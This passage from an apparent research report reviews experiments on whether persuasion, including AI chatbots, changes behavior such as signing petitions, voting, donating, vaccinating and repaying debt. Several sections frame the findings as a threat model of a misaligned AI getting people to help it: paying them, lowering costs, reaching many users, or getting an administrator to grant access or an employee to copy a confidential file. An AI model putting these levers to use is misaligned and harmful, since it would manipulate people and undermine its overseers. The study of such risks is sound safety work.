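| Cost of the act (*c*) | Chance of acting at *a* = 0 | Chance of acting at *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 88% | 92% |
| 0 (moderate) | 50% | 62% |
| 3 (hard) | 5% | 8% |

The same change of mind raises the share of people who do the moderate act by 12 percentage points, but adds only about 3 or 4 points for the easy and hard acts. This is because nearly everyone already does the easy act and hardly anyone is close to doing the hard one. An experimenter would therefore conclude that persuasion works well after measuring only the moderate act, but that it barely works after measuring only the hard one.

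On this account, LaPiere's results need not be strange, because it was easy to refuse Chinese guests by letter and hard to refuse them in person. A mildly prejudiced manager would refuse them only by letter, and only a very prejudiced one would also refuse them in person.

The formula subtracts cost from attitude, so lowering the cost by 0.5 has the same effect as raising the attitude by 0.5. Raising the probability of the hard act to 50% takes a rise of 3 in the attitude, six times the change in the example, or an equal fall in the cost. A wage, a lift to the clinic or a form that needs only a signature can all lower the cost. An AI that could pay people or simplify a task might therefore change behavior much more than one that could only argue.

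The small gain on the hard act matters more when the AI can approach more people. Among a million people like the one in the example, about 28,000 more would do it. If the AI needs one particular administrator to do it, the chance that she will is still only 8 percent.

One weakness of the model is that Kaiser infers the strength of people's attitudes from what they do. Someone who does difficult things for the environment has, by that measure, a strong environmental attitude, so a gap between attitude and behavior is hard to find almost by definition. This also differs from the usual practice of measuring attitudes with surveys, in which people can overstate what they would do. In its simplest form, the model treats an act as equally difficult for everyone, though a day without pay is harder on a cleaner than on a surgeon. The formula also does not predict how far a conversation moves anyone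 along the scale, so the rise of 0.5 is only an example.

### Which targets change behavior most

If an act's difficulty matters this much, programs that make the act easier should do better than programs that inform people or argue with them. Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024), in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, reviewed meta-analyses from several fields to compare such programs. Among programs aimed at individuals, those targeting knowledge ranked lowest, followed by those targeting general skills, general attitudes and beliefs. Programs targeting habits or attitudes toward the specific behavior ranked near the top. This supports Fishbein and Ajzen's point that convincing people that getting a particular vaccine would be good for them changes behavior more than convincing them that vaccines are a good thing,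 which does little.

Albarracín told Neuroscience News, in *Predicting Human Behavior and How We Can Change It*, that programs targeting knowledge, general attitudes, beliefs, legal and administrative sanctions or trustworthiness have "negligible effects". Giving people access, such as providing health insurance to encourage healthy behavior, can do more. In Webb and Sheeran's data, incentives were the only technique with a large effect on intentions, above 0.80 units.

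These findings weaken the idea that an AI would need to win people over to its general aims. They also weaken the hope that penalties would stop people from helping it, though the evidence is less relevant here. The review deals with problems such as epidemics and environmental damage, and a fine for littering is a poor model of a prison sentence for stealing classified files. Most of these programs also ask people to do something good for themselves or others, unlike an AI seeking illicit help.

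Many studies still don't measure behavior. In *The persuasive impact of attitudinal, behavioral, and combined message statements*, Zhou and Albarracín (2026) ran two experiments with 1,506 people in total. Messages that combined an evaluation with an action, such as "The car was good, and I bought it", persuaded people more than messages with only one of the two. But the participants only rated products and said whether they intended to buy them.

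### What correlations cannot show

A correlation measures whether people who score higher on one thing also score higher on another, not the size of the gap between saying and doing. If everyone gave to charity exactly a tenth of what they had promised, the correlation between promises and gifts would be perfect, but 90 percent of the promised money would still be missing. In LaPiere's study, by contrast, all but one of the establishments served the couple, so there was almost no difference in behavior for any attitude to predict.

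A correlation also does not show what causes what. People who already exercise tend to like exercise and to keep doing it, so past habit may explain much of the link. Conner and Norman find that controlling for past behavior lowers the average correlation with later behavior from 0.30 to 0.14 for attitudes and from 0.42 to 0.22 for intentions. These adjusted figures may be slightly too low, because researchers usually measure past and future behavior in the same way, which makes the two look more alike than they are. They are still the better guide to persuasion, since a persuader usually wants people to do something they were not already doing.

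The correlations are least informative about the rarest acts. Suppose one person in 1,000 would join a banned group, and attitude alone decides who does, so the members are exactly the most sympathetic 0.1 percent. If sympathy follows a bell curve, its correlation with joining would be only about 0.11, because the vast majority of people, including many strong sympathizers, would not join. A survey could therefore find a very weak correlation even where attitude alone decided who acted, so a weak correlation at levels 5 and 6 of the compliance scale would not show that changing people's minds has no effect there.

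## Survey experiments with a real action at the end

Survey experiments recruit people, usually for pay, and randomly assign them messages or conversations. Most then measure only opinions. A few recent ones also test whether persuasion changes behavior, by giving all participants the chance to sign a petition, donate to a charity or make an investment, and recording who does.

### Opinions and stated votes

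*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) reported experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. Supplying facts and evidence worked best of the eight persuasion strategies that the researchers wrote into the models' instructions. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

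*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US, people whose AI argued for Kamala Harris were 3.1 points more likely to say they would vote for her than people whose AI argued for Donald Trump. The equivalent gap for Trump was 2.2 points. The gaps for the two main candidates were 8.4 and 9.8 points in Canada, and 9.5 and 6.3 points in Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two AIs arguing for opposing candidates, so a single conversation had a smaller effect. Even so, the effects look large compared with those of political advertising, which probably shifts vote choices by less than one point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai.

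All these figures describe what people said they would do if the election were that day. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Some may have resisted for that reason, and others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

### Petitions, donations and clicks

Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments did more than ask people's opinions. In September 2025 and March 2026, 14,779 British adults took part, some more than once. Participants discussed with an AI one of several real petitions on causes such as voting reform, nuclear disarmament and the treatment of mother pigs. The researchers instructed the AI to get participants to sign without revealing this aim. A comparison group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling or fluoride.

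To sign, participants had to go to a separate web page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and press a button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

The first round offered three more ways to help. Participants could give the organization part of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They could raise up to £3 for it by clicking on the screen, at 3 pence a click. They could also decide whether the money raised should stay with the organization or go to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The table gives the difference between people who had a persuasive conversation and people who had a neutral one.

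| Act | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Sending charity money to the organization rather than elsewhere | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Giving from the bonus | +4.9% of the bonus, or 8 pence | Not offered |
| Clicking (up to 100 times) | +2.3 clicks | Not offered |

The AI had its largest effects on whether participants signed a petition and on what they did with money they could not have kept. It was less successful at getting them to give their own money or effort. The extra clicks were worth about 7 pence per person, and without the petition on child poverty, the effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant. The units differ too much for a strict ranking, but the pattern fits Kaiser's cost model, in which the same persuasion changes some actions much more than others.

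Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed earlier randomized experiments on petition signing. The effects of their AI conversations were comparable to, and often larger than, those of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing. The comparison probably overstates the AI's relative effect, because its participants had agreed to a conversation that lasted about seven minutes, whereas people can close the door on a canvasser.

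### Why the missing correlation is weak evidence

The petition experiments are best known for finding almost no correlation between effects on support and effects on signing. But the first round's correlation of 0.05 came from only 15 conditions, so it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55. The second round's 0.18 came from only eight, which gives a range of about −0.60 to 0.79. Both results are compatible with a true correlation of 0.4, which would make effects on support a fairly useful guide to effects on signing.

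Random error makes the problem worse. The first round had roughly 430 people in each condition, so chance could move a condition's signing rate by as much as 5 points in either direction. With about 1,000 people per strategy in the second round, chance could still move a rate by up to 3 points, and only 7.5 points separated the best strategy from the worst. Errors of this size pull an observed correlation toward zero, even when the true link is strong. The correlation also compares types of conversation, so it cannot show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

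Other findings from the same experiments are better evidence that opinions and signatures moved separately. After the conversation, participants rated how much they had learned from it. In the first round, conditions with higher ratings also tended to raise support more (r = 0.87), but the ratings had no detectable link with signing (r = −0.15). The second round produced nearly the same correlations. Fifteen conditions were therefore enough to reveal a strong relationship with support, although a link with signing would be harder to detect because signing is a noisier measure.

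The second round compared eight strategies. In one, the AI supplied facts about the issue. In others, it helped participants plan when and how to sign, led them through a series of growing commitments, or asked them to imagine regretting having done nothing. A combined strategy let the AI choose freely among the rest.

| Strategy | Effect on signing |
|---|---|
| Combined | +23.7 points |
| Planning when and how to act | +21.2 points |
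| Growing commitments | +20.6 points |
| Facts about the issue | +16.2 points |

Facts about the issue increased support the most and signing the least. Across the eight strategies, the effect on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standardized units, and some strategies had no significant effect. But all eight raised signing by at least 16 points, so an AI that was bad at changing opinions could still have collected many signatures.

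The strategies may have worked about equally well because they were similar. In each, an AI discussed a cause with the participant for several minutes and tried to get them to sign. No group talked to an AI that asked for a signature without giving reasons, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the request. If the request accounts for most of the effect, better arguments would add little, and the number of people an AI can reach would matter more than its skill at arguing.

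### Persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters

Most of the gain in signing came from people who already supported the petition, which makes it less puzzling that people signed without changing their opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues counted people as supporters if they had rated the petition above 5 on a seven-point scale before the conversation, so the non-supporters, whose opinions moved most, included undecided people as well as opponents. Someone who starts at 6 or 7 has little room to move up the scale, but a check by the researchers suggested that this did not explain the pattern. They had not committed to this split in advance, so it deserves less confidence than the main effects.

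The experiments on voting provide some independent support. In the US, Lin and colleagues found that the AI changed candidate preferences mostly among people on the other side, while supporters of its own candidate became more likely to say they would vote. Trump supporters rated their chance of voting 2.6 points higher after talking to a pro-Trump AI, and Harris supporters 2.4 points higher after talking to a pro-Harris one. Neither AI detectably changed how likely the rival's supporters said they were to vote. Most supporters had already put their chance of voting at 100 percent, so their ratings could not rise. Among the others, the AI for their own candidate raised the rating 4.0 points more than the rival's AI did for Trump supporters, and 5.2 points more for Harris supporters.

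In Poland, the AI that argued for Rafał Trzaskowski raised his supporters' voting intentions by 4.4 points, but the AI that argued for Karol Nawrocki had no detectable effect on the intentions of Nawrocki's supporters. In Canada, neither AI raised turnout intentions among its candidate's supporters overall, but intentions rose by more than 5 points after the chat among supporters who had been less than certain to vote. The chat may not have caused all of that rise, since people who give a low answer once tend to give a more typical one the next time.

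The petition results are better evidence about popular requests than about sinister ones, because mobilization needs people who already agree. Many people already oppose child poverty, so an AI seeking signatures for a petition against it could ignore the unconvinced. Very few people already favor copying a confidential file for an outsider, so an AI trying to get the file would have to find one of those few, change someone's mind, or get someone to comply in some other way.

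### Investments, public policy and supplements

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested the company's model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, across three domains. In public policy, participants considered a proposal such as ending tax breaks for private schools. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between a stronger food supplement and a gentler one.

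Participants first gave their view. A third then read cards that mostly favored one side, and the rest talked to an AI that was secretly arguing for one side. In half of those conversations, the researchers told the AI to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive.

After stating a final view, participants faced two decisions. The first was whether to commit in principle, by signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser. The second was whether to donate from a bonus, invest a bonus in the plan they had just chosen, or give up part of a bonus for a trial of their preferred supplement. The table pools the two AI groups. In each cell, the first figure is for people who read cards and the second for people who talked to the AI.

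| Domain | Switched to the promoted side | Made an in-principle commitment | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35%, 64% | 17%, 19% | 52%, 61% |
| Public policy | 31%, 48% | 34%, 40% | 12%, 15% |
| Health | 46%, 48% | 20%, 21% | 10%, 10% |

The first column covers only people who initially held the opposing view. Two of the six differences in commitments were statistically significant, one in finance for investing the bonus and one in public policy for signing the petition.

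In finance and public policy, AI conversations moved opinions far more than actions, as the argument about AI predicts. In finance, they raised opinion switching by 29 points and investing by 9. In health, neither opinions nor behavior moved much. The effects on both opinions and money were largest in finance and smallest in health. Three domains are too few to establish a pattern, but like the programs that Webb and Sheeran compared, they differ from one another far more than the petition conversations did.

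The AI's effects look smaller than they would against a neutral chat because the comparison group's cards were persuasive too. This matters most in health, where the cards took the form of reviews from focus groups and changed more minds than those in other domains. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable in the health conversations. The weak result there may reflect strong cards and poorer AI conversations as much as any special resistance to health advice.

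The investment decision has a different problem, because participants backed whichever plan they had ended up with, including plans the AI had argued against. Some of the 9-point rise may come from people who felt surer of their own judgment after talking it over. That would be an effect on behavior, but those people would not be doing what the AI had argued for.

The money was also less real than it seemed, because Akbulut and colleagues had invented the charities, funds and supplements and revealed this only at the end. Participants who believed the story thought they faced a real choice, but those who suspected it was false had less reason to hold back.

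Instructing the AI to manipulate people made little difference to their behavior. In the public policy conversations, 30 percent of the AI's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when the researchers asked for them, compared with 9 percent when they did not. But the two AI groups did not differ significantly on either kind of commitment in any domain. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behavior. This does not show that guilt backfires, because an AI may use it when someone is already resisting.

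Indian participants were more willing than British or American ones to make both kinds of commitment in health and public policy, although the conversations and cards had strengthened their beliefs less. This shows that readiness to act differs between populations, which a survey of beliefs would miss. The figures combine people who talked to an AI with people who read cards, so they don't show that the AI had more influence in India.

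### A charity appeal and its effect months later

In their donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues paid 18 professional canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000 for the best results. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors. The researchers told the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

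The AI's lead over the canvassers, 21.3 pence to 6.6, came from both more donors and larger donations. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and donors gave about 13 pence more on average. Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including how much it had helped them plan a donation.

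The canvassers had a week's notice but no practice on the chat platform, and they had to type their appeals to strangers. They might have done better in person. The result still fits poorly with the idea that AI persuasion changes only opinions, since the AI's advantage over professionals was at least as clear for money as for opinions.

In September 2026, the researchers invited participants from all four experiments to a follow-up survey. In it, 2,782 people who had discussed political issues with an AI or a human persuader in the three earlier experiments rated their views again. People from the donation experiment received another £1 and decided how much of it to donate.

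| Outcome | Soon after the conversation | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Political opinions, AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Political opinions, human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not detectable) |
| Donation, AI | 21.3 pence | Not detectable |
| Donation, canvassers | 6.6 pence | Not detectable |

Participants gave the opinion ratings 5 to 10 months after the conversations and made the new donation decisions about four and a half months after. About 14 percent of the AI's original effect on opinions remained. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, 36 to 42 percent remained after one month, so the effect probably fades quickly at first and then more slowly. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

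At least part of the large original shift was probably sincere, because a small effect remained 10 months later. Participants who had only said what the researchers seemed to want would have had little reason to say it again. The same reasoning can't show that the donations were sincere, because no measurable effect on them remained.

The donation result is less conclusive than it looks. Only 341 people had the neutral chat in that experiment, and the immediate estimate of the AI's effect already had a margin of error of nearly 5 pence. With fewer people at the follow-up, a lasting effect of a few pence could have gone undetected. The comparison between the AI and the canvassers is more precise. The AI's lead fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 at the follow-up, with a plausible range from −2.2 to 5.0, so most of it had disappeared. The researchers had also not registered the follow-up in advance.

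These results describe the effect of a single conversation. A person who talks to the same AI every day might hear the appeal again before the last one had worn off. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated appeals as a question for future research. It matters more to AI influence than how long the effect of one chat lasts, because an AI that people use daily would seldom have only one chance to persuade them.

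### Climate beliefs and a tedious task

Participants in the AI experiments mostly had to do something quick. A much larger study without AI, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), compared 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change among 59,440 participants in 63 countries. It measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information, and work on a tedious task that led to tree planting.

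The task was deliberately dull. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* describes it as searching screens of numbers for particular combinations, which took concentration and which participants could skip. The paper analyzes data from 60 countries, and its comparison group read a passage from a work of literature.

The best treatment for each outcome was different.

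| Outcome | Most effective treatment | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making climate change feel closer to home | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | 2.6% |
| Sharing information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Tree planting | None | None |

No treatment increased tree planting, and several reduced it. According to Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, some of the treatments that increased sharing the most also reduced action. A persuader who chose among these treatments by how many people agreed to share something would sometimes have picked one that made people do less.

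The drop has several possible explanations. Some treatments took effort, and people who have just written a letter may have less patience for a page of numbers. Some participants may have felt they had already done their part. Strong negative emotions might also make a problem seem too large for one person's work to matter. The outcome measures alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

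In a separate tournament, Sinclair and colleagues tested 17 strategies on 7,624 American adults, aiming to find some that encouraged sharing without reducing action. But they mainly measured intentions, such as whether people planned to drive less. The 63-country results give reason to doubt that gains in intentions would carry over to a task that takes work.

Compared with these treatments, AI conversations did well at getting people to sign petitions and increased effort at least somewhat. The comparison is loose, because a short exercise is a much weaker treatment than a seven-minute conversation about one cause, and clicking for a charity is easier than searching for numbers. Still, both approaches had the least success with sustained effort.

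### Paid attention, windfall money and cheap acts

Participants in the AI experiments had a reason to start the conversation because they were paid, typically about £12 an hour. Once they started, they seem to have listened willingly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but they stayed for seven on average. The difficulty for a persuader is probably getting people to start. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that reaching people, rather than choosing the right technique, may be the main bottleneck for AI that tries to change behavior.

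An AI that people already use for work or companionship would not face that bottleneck, because its users start the conversations themselves and it could make an appeal during one. None of these experiments tested an appeal from an AI that people already knew and trusted, so their results could understate such an AI's influence, or overstate it if people resent an assistant that starts lobbying them.

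The money in these experiments was a windfall. A person who has just received an unexpected pound may give away 20 pence of it more easily than 20 pence from their wages, and even the full pound was only about five minutes' pay. The petition experiments varied the bonus from 50 pence to £4. The AI raised giving by 8 pence across all the bonuses and by 12 pence among people with bonuses of £2 or £4. Both increases were about 4 percent of the average bonus in each case, but the range of bonuses is far too narrow to predict what would happen with a month's salary.

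Almost everything participants did belongs at level 2 on the compliance scale. An AI might gain leverage from acts at that level, since approving an access request is about as quick as signing a petition. But an administrator who approves a request is using an employer's authority and may have to answer for the result. Participants in these experiments weren't risking their jobs or their savings, unlike a borrower who gets a call from a lender's AI about an overdue loan and has to decide whether to pay it out of the household budget.

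## Field experiments on voting, vaccination and debt

In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign treatments to people in their ordinary lives and record what they do. For example, they might mail a letter to half the homes on a list and then check public records to see who voted. Many recipients will throw the letter away unopened, a problem survey experiments avoid by paying participants for their attention.

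The Spokesman-Review reports that Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, expects campaigns will find it very hard to get people to talk to a chatbot at all outside an experiment.

### The persuasion rate

A gain of 8 percentage points is more impressive if few people were left to win over, or if few people saw the message. Economists allow for both with the persuasion rate. As DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, explain, it estimates the percentage of people who change their behavior among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded. If nobody in the comparison group gets the message, the formula is

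*f* = (*t* − *c*) / (*e* × (1 − *c*))

where *t* is the share of the treated group who act, *c* is the share of the comparison group who act, and *e* is the share of the treated group who get the message.

*Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) reports an experiment in which researchers mailed letters to registered voters in Michigan before a primary. Turnout was 29.7 percent among people who got no letter and 37.8 percent among people whose letter listed their own voting record and their neighbors'. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 points, but it could only win over the 70.3 percent who would otherwise not have voted. The persuasion rate is therefore 8.1 / 70.3, or 11.5 percent, if everyone read the letter, and 23 percent if only half did.

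Researchers seldom know how many people read a letter, or whether the readers would otherwise have behaved like everyone else. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual measure, the persuasion rate, often overstates the share of people a message causes to act. Its name is also a little misleading, because it counts everyone who acts because of the message, including people who felt shamed or reminded but never changed their minds.

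### Choosing a candidate

Political campaigns try to change which candidate people choose and whether they vote. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on how campaign contact and advertising affect Americans' choice of candidate, and found an average effect of zero. Their own nine experiments on personal contact also had an average effect of zero.

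Ballots are secret, so researchers usually have to ask people whom they chose. The campaigns mostly failed to change even what people said, so their zero effect on vote choice is not an example of the attitude–behavior gap. Lin and colleagues' AI conversations, by contrast, changed stated votes in three countries. The AI may have been more persuasive, but voters in a real campaign also hear from both sides for months and can ignore either.

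Some groups may also be open to persuasion even when the average effect is zero. In a brief for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America, an organization that canvasses voters, ran early experiments to find such groups and then concentrated on them. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, past experience and intuition would have. An AI that talked to millions of people could run such experiments all the time.

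### Getting people to vote

Turnout is easier to study because public records show who voted. Shortly before the August 2006 primary, Gerber and colleagues sent one of four letters to each of about 80,000 households and nothing to another 100,000. All four letters told people to do their civic duty and vote.

| Letter | Turnout | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% | 1.8 points |
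| Notice that researchers would check who voted | 32.2% | 2.5 points |
| The household's own voting record | 34.5% | 4.8 points |
| The household's record and the neighbors' | 37.8% | 8.1 points |

The last two letters also promised an updated chart after the election. Threatening to tell the neighbors raised turnout about as much as a visit from a canvasser, and it cost $1.93 per extra vote, compared with roughly $20 for canvassing.

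None of the letters argued for a candidate, and the most effective one worked mainly by letting neighbors know who had failed to vote. The technique has two drawbacks for an AI. It draws attention to whoever uses it, and many recipients phoned to demand that the senders take them off the mailing list. It also depends on the neighbors approving of the act, and an employee who refuses to copy a confidential file has no reason to fear the neighbors finding out. At level 5 of the compliance scale, shame usually makes people less willing to help, unless someone threatens to expose a different secret.

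The Michigan election was also quiet, with statewide turnout of only 17.7 percent, which left many occasional voters to mobilize. Vote Forward, a group that contacts voters, says that turnout efforts tend to work less well in elections that attract a lot of attention, and that the effect of each message has shrunk as voters receive more of them.

Automated and digital messages have had much smaller effects. Northeastern University reports that text messages added 2.5 voters per 1,000 people in the 2018 US midterms. Kling and Stratmann found that automated calls added about three votes per 1,000 people in the 2014 midterms. Effects of this size could still matter in a close election if an AI reached millions of people.

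A 2024 campaign around Houston did not raise turnout. It targeted about 148,000 conservative voters whom a model had identified as likely to distrust elections. Roughly half of them received online videos, display ads, text messages, television spots and postcards about the laws that protect Texas elections. According to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, most measures of trust did not improve either, although similar messages had large effects in recent survey experiments. Because the campaign aimed to build trust, it is a weak test of whether digital advertising can raise turnout. The trust result is more informative because it shows how much of an effect on attitudes can disappear when people are free to ignore the messages.

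An AI conversation costs little, like a text message, but can answer questions, like a canvasser. The ability to answer questions could matter, because research has generally found personal contact more effective than mail and phone calls (Northeastern Global News, 2026). Studies of AI and voting have mostly measured intentions, so they don't show whether an AI conversation's effect on voting is closer to that of a text or a canvasser. A chatbot that gave voters information about party positions improved their knowledge by about 13 points on issues they cared about, but had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote (Macdonald, 2026).

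### Nudges and a payment for vaccination

*Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021) tested ways to get more people in Sweden vaccinated. The researchers recruited 8,286 adults under 50 from a survey panel as vaccines became available to each age group. They offered some participants 200 kronor, about $24, to get vaccinated within 30 days. Others got one of three "nudges", which encourage a choice without paying for it or removing other options. These participants either listed four people who would benefit if they got vaccinated, wrote down arguments that might convince someone else to get vaccinated, or took a quiz about the vaccines. Participants were paid for their attention, as in a survey experiment, but the researchers checked national vaccination records to see what people did.

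| Treatment | Effect on intention to get vaccinated | Effect on vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of $24 | +3.7 points | +4.2 points |
| Listing four people who would benefit | +2.2 points | +1.4 points |
| Writing arguments for someone else | +2.7 points | +1.3 points |
| All three nudges together | +1.8 points | +1.2 points |

The payment clearly raised vaccination, but none of the nudges had a statistically significant effect on it. This is only thin evidence of an attitude–behavior gap, because the combined effect of the nudges on vaccination has a margin of error of a little over 2 points, so the whole gain in intentions could have carried over into action. The evidence that payment worked better than the nudges is stronger, since the 3.1-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

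In the comparison group, 83.2 percent of people said they would get vaccinated within 30 days, but 71.6 percent did. Many people therefore wanted the vaccine but had not got around to it. The payment may have worked mostly by giving them a reason to go now, rather than by changing their minds.

Surveys about hypothetical payments can give very different results from real offers. Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch (2022), in *Payments and freedoms*, asked 782 unvaccinated people in Germany whether they would get vaccinated for various sums. Their willingness did not rise significantly until the payment reached €3,250. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* summarizes another German study, in which €50 was enough to raise intentions by 2 to 3 points. Both studies measured stated intentions, whereas in Sweden a real offer of about €25 changed what people did.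 The populations differed, but people may be bad at predicting how a small payment would affect them, or may not like to admit that it would.

The same paper summarizes an American trial in which text reminders raised vaccination by 3.57 percentage points. In the Swedish trial, reminders made no detectable difference. Reminders probably help most when many people are willing to act but few have done so yet, and in Sweden most participants got vaccinated without them.

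### A chatbot for parents

In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer parents' questions about the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. The study covered 2,671 parents of girls in 180 classes at ten Chinese middle schools. The researchers randomly assigned each class either to get the chatbot for two weeks or to carry on as usual. Parents had to pay for the vaccine themselves, at $48 to $183 a dose.

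After two weeks, 7.1 percent of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 percent of other parents. About half of the chatbot group had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6 percent of other parents. The chatbot had no detectable effect on parents' willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine, so a survey of attitudes alone would have missed its effect on behavior.

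Most of the gain came from appointments, for which the only evidence was parents' own reports. Official records showed that 17 girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine, compared with one in the other group. The version most parents preferred was in short supply, with waits of half a year or more, so some appointments may not have led to a vaccination. The researchers sent parents the link every four days, and these reminders could account for part of the effect.

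About 81 percent of parents in the chatbot group used it, so engagement was less of a problem than Porter's warning might suggest, although a typical session lasted only three minutes. But these parents had volunteered for a health study through their daughters' schools, and people would probably be less receptive to a chatbot from a stranger. The chatbot also explained where and how to book a vaccination, so it made getting vaccinated easier as well as answering parents' worries. The trial did not separate these effects.

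These trials look different when measured by persuasion rate rather than by raw results. The table's figures are based on the assumption that everyone in the treated group received the treatment.

| Treatment | Share who acted without it | Gain | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civic duty letter | 29.7% | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Letter with neighbors' voting records | 29.7% | 8.1 points | 12% |
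| Vaccine payment in Sweden | 71.6% | 4.2 points | 15% |
| Vaccine chatbot in China | 1.8% | 5.3 points | 5% |

The chatbot roughly quadrupled the share of parents who acted, while the Swedish payment raised vaccination by only 6 percent of its original level. But the payment led a larger share of the people who would not otherwise have acted to do so.

### Debt collection calls in China

In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues studied a more demanding request, the repayment of overdue loans. A large Chinese online lender had both people and AI systems phone borrowers, explain the consequences of not paying and try to get them to promise to pay soon. Choi and colleagues measured the share of the overdue amount that each collected, counting later payments as worth slightly less.

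The lender ran a randomized test. Each month it randomly selected a tenth of the larger debts owed by borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time. Human callers handled half of these debts throughout. AI callers handled the other half from the second to the fifth day overdue, and human callers took over on the sixth.

| Days overdue | How much less the lender collected when AI called first |
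|---|---|
| 2 | 9 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 0.7 points |

By day 5, the AI callers had collected about a quarter less than the human callers. Most of the gap closed soon after human callers took over, but a small part remained a year later.

Choi and colleagues used the lender's rules for small debts to estimate what happens if human callers never take over. AI callers kept nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less remaining, while human callers took over larger ones by day 6. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so comparing borrowers just below and just above the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity design, is close to a randomized experiment. The AI callers collected 9 points less than human callers by day 30 and about 5 points less after a year.

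At the end of the year, the gap was smallest for borrowers with good credit scores, at about 2 points. A reminder may be enough for someone who has the money and forgot to pay. Borrowers with poor scores probably find it harder to pay and need more persuading, which the AI was worse at. This fits Kaiser's cost model.

### Why the AI callers did worse

Choi and colleagues looked at the first call each borrower answered on the first day of calling. AI callers were 21 percentage points less likely than human callers to get a promise to pay. Borrowers who had promised a person were also 20 points more likely to pay by the end of the day than borrowers who had promised an AI. Borrowers may feel less bound by a promise to a machine. If the AI had only been bad at asking, the few promises it got should have come mainly from people who were going to pay anyway, and those people should have kept them.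 But borrowers chose whether to promise, so the comparison of payment rates is less reliable than the randomized ones.

Human callers also phoned more often, although that explained only a small part of the gap. They also more often called the borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues, which created social pressure similar to that in the Michigan letters. In April 2022, the lender stopped both kinds of caller from phoning these contacts before day 5. The gap through day 4 was 13.3 points before the change and 9.4 points after it, so social pressure probably accounts for some of the gap but not most of it.

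A few days of AI calls also seem to have harmed the lender's relationship with borrowers. Borrowers the AI had called first were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. Calls made by inexperienced staff or on weekends also collected less at first, but the shortfall mostly disappeared within days. But even those calls worked much better than the AI's, so an equally ineffective human caller might have done the same lasting damage.

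Every borrower in the study got calls from either an AI or a person, so it cannot show how much the AI achieved compared with no call. About 44 percent of borrowers who answered the AI's first call promised to pay, which suggests that the AI had some influence, though many of them might have paid anyway. Borrowers had also already agreed to repay their loans, an advantage an AI would not have when making a new and unwelcome request.

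### What newer AI callers might change

The AI callers in this study date from about 2021 and are much less capable than today's models. The lender introduced its first version in 2018, and the last version in the study was handling all AI calls by October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The callers had an obviously synthetic voice, sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and followed a script. Their calls lasted 28 seconds on average. The upgrades during the study mainly improved speech recognition and understanding, and a wide gap between AI and human callers remained.

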